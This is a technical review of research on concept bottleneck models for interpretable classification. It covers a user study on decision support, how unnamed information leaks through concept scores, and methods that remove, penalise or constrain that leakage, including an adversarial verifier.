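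Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models with 705 people in two controlled studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four conditions: no help; the model's answer; the answer with six concepts marked as present or absent; or the answer with the same concepts, which participants could change to see how the answer changed. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request".

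People judged 76% of the emails correctly without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% in each of the two conditions with concepts. The improvement over no help was statistically significant, but the differences between the three kinds of help were not. Among the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them judged 68% correctly, against 55% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). The overall figures imply that both groups judged roughly 87% of the other emails correctly, so the concepts seem to have helped people notice mistakes without making them reject correct answers.

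From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that people can be more accurate when they see the model's concepts as well as its answer, especially if they can change the concepts. They find this benefit only when a task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls. The first two conditions fit the sparrow task better than the email task, because most people don't know the two species but can see whether a chest has stripes.

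The third condition is harder to interpret. Access to the controls was assigned randomly, but participants chose whether to use them, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The sparrow study also excluded 209 of its 551 participants for failing attention checks or leaving the browser tab too often, so its results describe fairly attentive users.

Bogani and colleagues trained the detector and the head independently, so their results don't show how well people would do with a jointly trained model. The head of a jointly trained model can use small differences between concept scores, which their interface would hide because it shows each concept only as present or absent. Two sparrows with the same six boxes marked could then get different answers, with no explanation on the screen.

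## Should leakage be removed, or can training make it harmless?

Most researchers who write about leakage want to remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga, who disagrees, sorts their reasons into three groups: leakage makes interventions unpredictable, hides part of the model's reasoning, and can carry shortcuts that fail on new data.

The four-score code for "red wings", in which species A scored 0.95 and B 0.70, shows how an intervention can go wrong. Suppose a user sees that a bird of species B really does have red wings and raises the score to 1. The head then classifies the bird as species A, because the correction, though accurate, overwrote the difference between 0.70 and 0.95 that the head used to distinguish the species.

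In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with FashionMNIST, using eight broad concepts for ten kinds of clothing. A classifier given the true concepts is right only 60.0% of the time, partly because "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. Their ordinary joint bottleneck reached 91.2% accuracy from its concept scores, but this fell to about 60% as they replaced more of those scores with the true values.

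A user who reads that model's explanation of a T-shirt learns that it is a top, but not why the model ruled out a pullover. What the explanation leaves out may also be a shortcut, such as the reeds behind a bird. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that the worry about shortcuts is legitimate, but he treats it as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to answer it. His case is therefore incomplete, because people adopt bottlenecks partly to see what a prediction depends on.

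### What removal costs

The most direct remedy is to pass the head only a yes or a no for each concept, as Havasi and colleagues' hard bottleneck does, so that the head can't distinguish 0.70 from 0.95. Their autoregressive version also lets each concept depend on the earlier ones. This helps with the blurred photograph that could show species A (red wings and a long tail) or D (neither). The model can give red wings a probability of 0.5, then give a long tail a probability of 1 if the wings are red and 0 if they aren't. Averaging the head's predictions over the two possible lists gives A and D a probability of 0.5 each and rules out B and C.

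In Kalampalikis and colleagues' tests, the autoregressive model was 67.0% accurate on CUB, against 73.8% for an ordinary joint bottleneck, and took 14 times as long to train. On the clothing data, its accuracy was 52.3%. Havasi and colleagues also add a side channel that bypasses the concepts, like the residual layer of a post-hoc bottleneck. This can recover accuracy, but it also counts as leakage.

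*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Ragkousis and Parbhoo, uses decision trees to find and limit leakage. Trees suit this purpose because each split is a single, visible test. A split on whether the "red wings" score is above 0.5 uses only the concept. If a further split at 0.8 separates species A from B, it uses information that the concept doesn't contain, and an engineer can see that split and delete it.

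*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps continuous scores but penalises anything in them that the concept can't account for. For yes-or-no concepts, the training loss is, up to constant factors,

L = L_class + β · L_concept + γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the detector's output for concept j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output, and a gap between two species wide enough to survive the noise incurs a large penalty.

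The table shows class accuracy and the share of withheld, label-related information that remained in the representation.

| Data | Accuracy: no penalty | Weak | Strong | Information left: no penalty | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
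| CUB | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the strong penalty removed all of the measured leakage but also most of the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removed hardly any leakage. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a point on the three photo datasets.

With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, only 2.5% of the withheld information remained, yet the model still classified every shape correctly. Models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts reach about 30%. The representation must still have contained the shape, which the measure doesn't cover because the withheld properties in that test are the colours of the floor and wall.

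The penalty made interventions more reliable. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's errors, but it improved the penalised models, most of all those with a weak or medium penalty. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, corrections affected them almost identically.

Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts each class can use. Their method, CREAM, starts from a graph of permitted links, usually drawn up by subject experts, and removes all other connections. For example, "T-shirt" can depend only on "tops". With these restrictions, accuracy on the clothing data was about 57%, below the 60.0% achievable with the true concepts. When the graph restricted only the links between concepts, accuracy was 90.3%, or 67.6% if the scores of mutually exclusive concepts also had to add up to 1.

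They describe CREAM as free of leakage in specific scenarios, but their measure counts only accuracy above the 60.0% ceiling. In principle, a single "tops" score, s, could still separate all three classes. Suppose it is 0.99 for T-shirts, 0.90 for pullovers and 0.80 for shirts, and the head computes these class scores:

| Garment shown | s | T-shirt: 200s − 180 | Pullover: 100s − 85 | Shirt: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
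| T-shirt | 0.99 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Pullover | 0.90 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Shirt | 0.80 | −20 | −5 | 0 |

The right class always gets the highest score. Training evidently produced no such code on this dataset, but the restricted links don't rule one out.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried sequential training. They ranked the concepts so that each was highly informative about the label and overlapped little with earlier ones, then trained separate heads on the first 8, the first 16 and so on. On CUB, the sequential version was 72.09% accurate with 16 concepts and 73.75% with all 112. The jointly trained version reached 63.24% and 73.20%, so keeping the class loss away from the detector did not reduce accuracy here.

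Chen and colleagues call this a "zero-leakage protocol", but they report no measure of leakage for it, and Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with odd and even digits showed that sequential training can leak. The 72% accuracy doesn't in itself suggest leakage. When Chen and colleagues corrected the first 16 concepts, the matching head reached 88.7%, so those concepts contain enough information to reach 72% without leakage. The comparison with an ordinary sequential bottleneck, which reached 69.87%, is harder to interpret. With all 112 concepts the order should make no difference, so the gain of almost four points probably comes from other details of training.

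### Giving the extra information its own place

A model without leakage can't be more accurate than its concepts allow, and Espinosa Zarlenga bases his reply on this limit. He argues that incomplete concept sets are normal because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Even bottlenecks that get their concepts from a language model tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Since people are reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability, he concludes that the head needs access to information the concepts leave out.

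He therefore wants to control leakage instead of eliminating it. He divides the representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, into a part that an intervention changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

X is the image, Y is the label, R is all the remainders together, and −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain everything about the label that the true concepts lack. Localisation requires the changeable part to add as much information as the true concept would add to the other true concepts.

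If "red wings" is the only concept for the four species, true wing colour leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. If the remainder records whether the tail is long, it supplies the missing bit and the wing part still supplies the other, so both conditions hold. If the remainder records the species itself, it is sufficient, but the wing part adds no information, so localisation fails and the head can ignore any correction to the wings.

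Concept embedding models make room for the remainder inside each concept. For each photograph, the network computes two lists of numbers for "red wings", v⁺ for wings that are red and v⁻ for wings that aren't. It passes the head the mixture

ĉ · v⁺ + (1 − ĉ) · v⁻.

A user who sets ĉ to 1 selects v⁺. The network computed v⁺ from this photograph, so it can still contain information about the tail. Overwriting a single score would erase that information. Hybrid bottlenecks instead have unnamed units beside the named scores, like Mahinpei and colleagues' spare unit, and an intervention leaves the unnamed units unchanged.

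Extra capacity doesn't ensure that the head uses corrections to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on a version of CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. Correcting concepts made embedding models more accurate if their training had included random interventions, which replace a concept's score with the true value a quarter of the time. Corrections didn't help embedding models trained without random interventions, or a hybrid with 500 unnamed units. With all 112 concepts, the same models did respond to corrections, though less than an independently trained bottleneck did.

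His remedy adds a loss for the predictions that the model makes when every concept has its true value:

L_int = average of L_class(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g is the detector, f is the head, and C := c means that the true concepts replace the predicted ones. The unnamed units keep the values computed from the image. The head can lower this loss by using the true concepts and taking only the information they lack from the unnamed units. The loss needs one extra pass through the head, which lengthened training by 10% for an embedding model. As the weight on L_int grows, training approaches the independent regime.

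Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int achieves sufficiency, but the proof assumes localisation. For localisation he relies on the hypothesis that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that using a concept supplied in training is simpler than predicting it again and storing it elsewhere. That is plausible, but L_int would also be low if the remainder could recognise the species unaided. On a dataset of scenes with 717 classes and about 20 photographs per class, he also ran versions that randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training, to stop them from memorising the photographs.

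L_int also can't preserve information that an intervention overwrites. On AwA2 with only 9 of the 85 attributes, before any corrections, joint bottlenecks trained with L_int were more accurate than independent ones. Their accuracy dropped as concepts were corrected, because each concept had only one score, which the correction replaced.

### The test with 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's main evidence comes from the hybrid with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int. He compares it with an independently trained bottleneck that has the same 22 concepts and little leakage. The hybrid's accuracy was 73.31%, and the independent model's was 47.61%. They detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the independent model.

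He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two heads. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models with different random starting points shared only slightly more, 4.45, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared 2.01 with the independent model. He concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

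But the hybrid was 25.7 points more accurate than the independent model, so on at least a quarter of the test photographs, only the hybrid was right. The two models detect the named concepts equally well, so nearly all of this gain must come from information that no concept names, and a list of concepts can't explain the answers that depend on it.

The overlap of the top five weights is good evidence that the hybrid ranks the named concepts much as the independent model does, but it doesn't show how much the unnamed units contribute to a prediction. If each of the five most important concepts has a weight of 2, together they can add at most 10 to a class score, because their scores lie between 0 and 1. If each of the 500 unnamed units has a weight of 0.1 and an output of 1, together they add 50, but none of them appears in the top five. Their outputs also have no upper limit, so even a single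 unit with a small weight can have a large effect.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure that share for side channels. They calculate Shapley values for the concepts as a group, φ_c, and for the side channel, φ_y, and report

concept share = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y).

Suppose the concepts alone lower the class loss by 1.0, the side channel alone by 1.4 and the two together by 1.5. The concepts' Shapley value is the average of what they add alone (1.0) and what they add to the side channel (0.1), or 0.55. The side channel's value is the average of 1.4 and 0.5, or 0.95. The concept share is 0.55/1.5, or about 37%.

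They recommend keeping the share above one half by randomly switching off the whole side channel during training. On CUB, switching it off 80% of the time kept the share above one half even with only about a tenth of the concepts. With the side channel off only 10% of the time, the share fell below one half once they had removed roughly 40% of the concepts. In CREAM, higher shares also went with larger gains from corrections. A threshold of one half is lenient, since almost half of the model's predictive power can still come from unnamed information, but reporting the share would make the hybrid's results much easier to judge.

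The hybrid's response to corrections is weaker evidence than it seems, because L_int trains the model for nearly the same test. Espinosa Zarlenga also chose the weight of L_int by how well the models responded to corrections on validation data. In another experiment, he trained an ordinary network with L_int but no concept loss, treating 22 of its neurons as concept scores. Accuracy rose when he set those neurons to the true concepts. The neurons' own outputs matched the concepts with an average AUROC of 80.79%, which is impressive without a concept loss but far below the hybrid's 93.65%. A successful intervention therefore shows that the head can use a supplied concept, but not that the model's own score measures that concept well.

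Interventions can also succeed because they reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy after three corrections on CelebA, where the label is whether annotators called a face attractive. However, "attractive" is also one of the 40 concepts, and it comes first in their published ranking. If they used that ranking in the test, the first correction gave the model the label.

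Espinosa Zarlenga answers the objection that the hybrid's explanations are incomplete by arguing that experts often explain their decisions only partially, and that partial explanations are still useful. A leak-free model with the same incomplete concepts would explain no more and would be much less accurate.

If species A and B have red wings, C and D don't, and "red wings" is the only concept, a leak-free model gives A and B a probability of one half each. The concept fully explains that prediction, including its uncertainty. A hybrid model, which also uses information from a side channel, answers "A", and the concept explains only why the answer isn't C or D. The hybrid is better for someone who wants a correct identification and some of the reasons for it. An auditor who has to know everything a prediction depends on has reason to accept the less accurate leak-free model. CREAM partly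 avoids this choice because users can switch off its side channel and see what the model would have answered from the concepts alone.

### A helpful and a hostile selector

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, try to make concept explanations trustworthy by testing them against an opponent during training. A frozen concept extractor scores a long list of concepts for each image. A helpful selector picks a few of them, usually 32 for photographs, and a classifier called the verifier predicts the class from those scores alone. A hostile selector picks the same number from the same image to make the verifier give a wrong answer. The verifier isn't told which selector picked the concepts, and it can decline to answer.

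Two measures describe the result:

completeness = P(the verifier is right with the helpful selection)

soundness = P(the verifier is right or declines with the hostile selection).

The helpful selector minimises the class loss and the hostile one maximises it. The verifier minimises (1 − γ) · L_helpful + γ · L_hostile, so γ sets how strongly training makes it resist deception. After training, only the helpful selector is used.

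The hostile selector makes it harder for the helpful selector and the verifier to develop a private code like the one that Jethani and colleagues found with single pixels. Suppose the helpful selector showed "reeds" for every bird of species A and "sky" for every bird of species B, whatever the scores. The hostile selector could then show "sky" for a bird of species A, and the verifier would answer "B". To lower its loss, the verifier would have to stop relying on which concepts it is shown.

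But the hostile selector can only show or hide scores, not change them. If the "red wings" score is 0.95 for species A and 0.70 for species B, the verifier can use the difference to tell the species apart, and soundness can still be perfect. The method therefore guards against codes in the choice of concepts, but not against leakage within the scores.

It also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which depends on precision. For a given class, this is the chance that another image with the same values for all the selected concepts gives the same answer to "is it this class?" The selected concepts then carry at least

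H(class) − H(precision)

bits of information about whether the image belongs to the class, where H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with that probability. If half of the images belong to the class and precision is 0.95, the minimum is 1 − 0.29, or 0.71 bits.

To infer precision from the verifier's errors, researchers need to know how strongly concepts correlate across classes and how effective the hostile selector is compared with the helpful one. Turan and colleagues say that researchers cannot, in general, estimate either from data. Precision is also hard to measure directly when the scores are continuous, since two photographs rarely have exactly the same values. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation and don't claim to have measured the guarantee.

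The table gives each model's accuracy and the verifier's soundness. The verifier's accuracy is its completeness. COCOLogic contains photographs whose classes are defined by logical rules, and the CLEVR-Hans datasets contain artificial scenes whose classes are defined by combinations of objects.

| Data | Ordinary network | Linear bottleneck | Non-linear bottleneck | Verifier | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
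| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 75.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 75.4% | 97.87% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 100.00% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 100.00% |

The verifier did best on three of the five datasets and was the least accurate model on ImageNet. On the photographs, the bottlenecks received concept scores that were already sparse, while the selectors could choose from the full list. This may explain part of the verifier's lead. High soundness is not enough by itself, because a verifier that always declines would score 100%. An earlier version of the method, which selects pixels, had 96.3% soundness on CIFAR-100 but only 15.3% accuracy.

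Turan and colleagues also tested how shortcuts affect accuracy. They trained models on CLEVR-Hans scenes in which an irrelevant feature, such as a grey cube, was linked to a class, then tested them on scenes without that link. When every training image contained the shortcut, the verifier was 94.2% accurate on CLEVR-Hans3 and the non-linear bottleneck was 95.0% accurate. When 105 training images (1%) lacked the shortcut, the verifier's accuracy rose to 97.1%, while the bottleneck's barely changed, at 94.8%. On CLEVR-Hans7, the verifier was more accurate in both cases, by 1.5 and 2.0 points respectively.

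The hostile selector may explain why even a small number of clean images helped on CLEVR-Hans3. If grey cubes appear only with one class, showing a grey cube never misleads the verifier. Once a few scenes from other classes contain one, the hostile selector can show it to make the verifier misclassify the scene, and the verifier learns to rely less on grey cubes.
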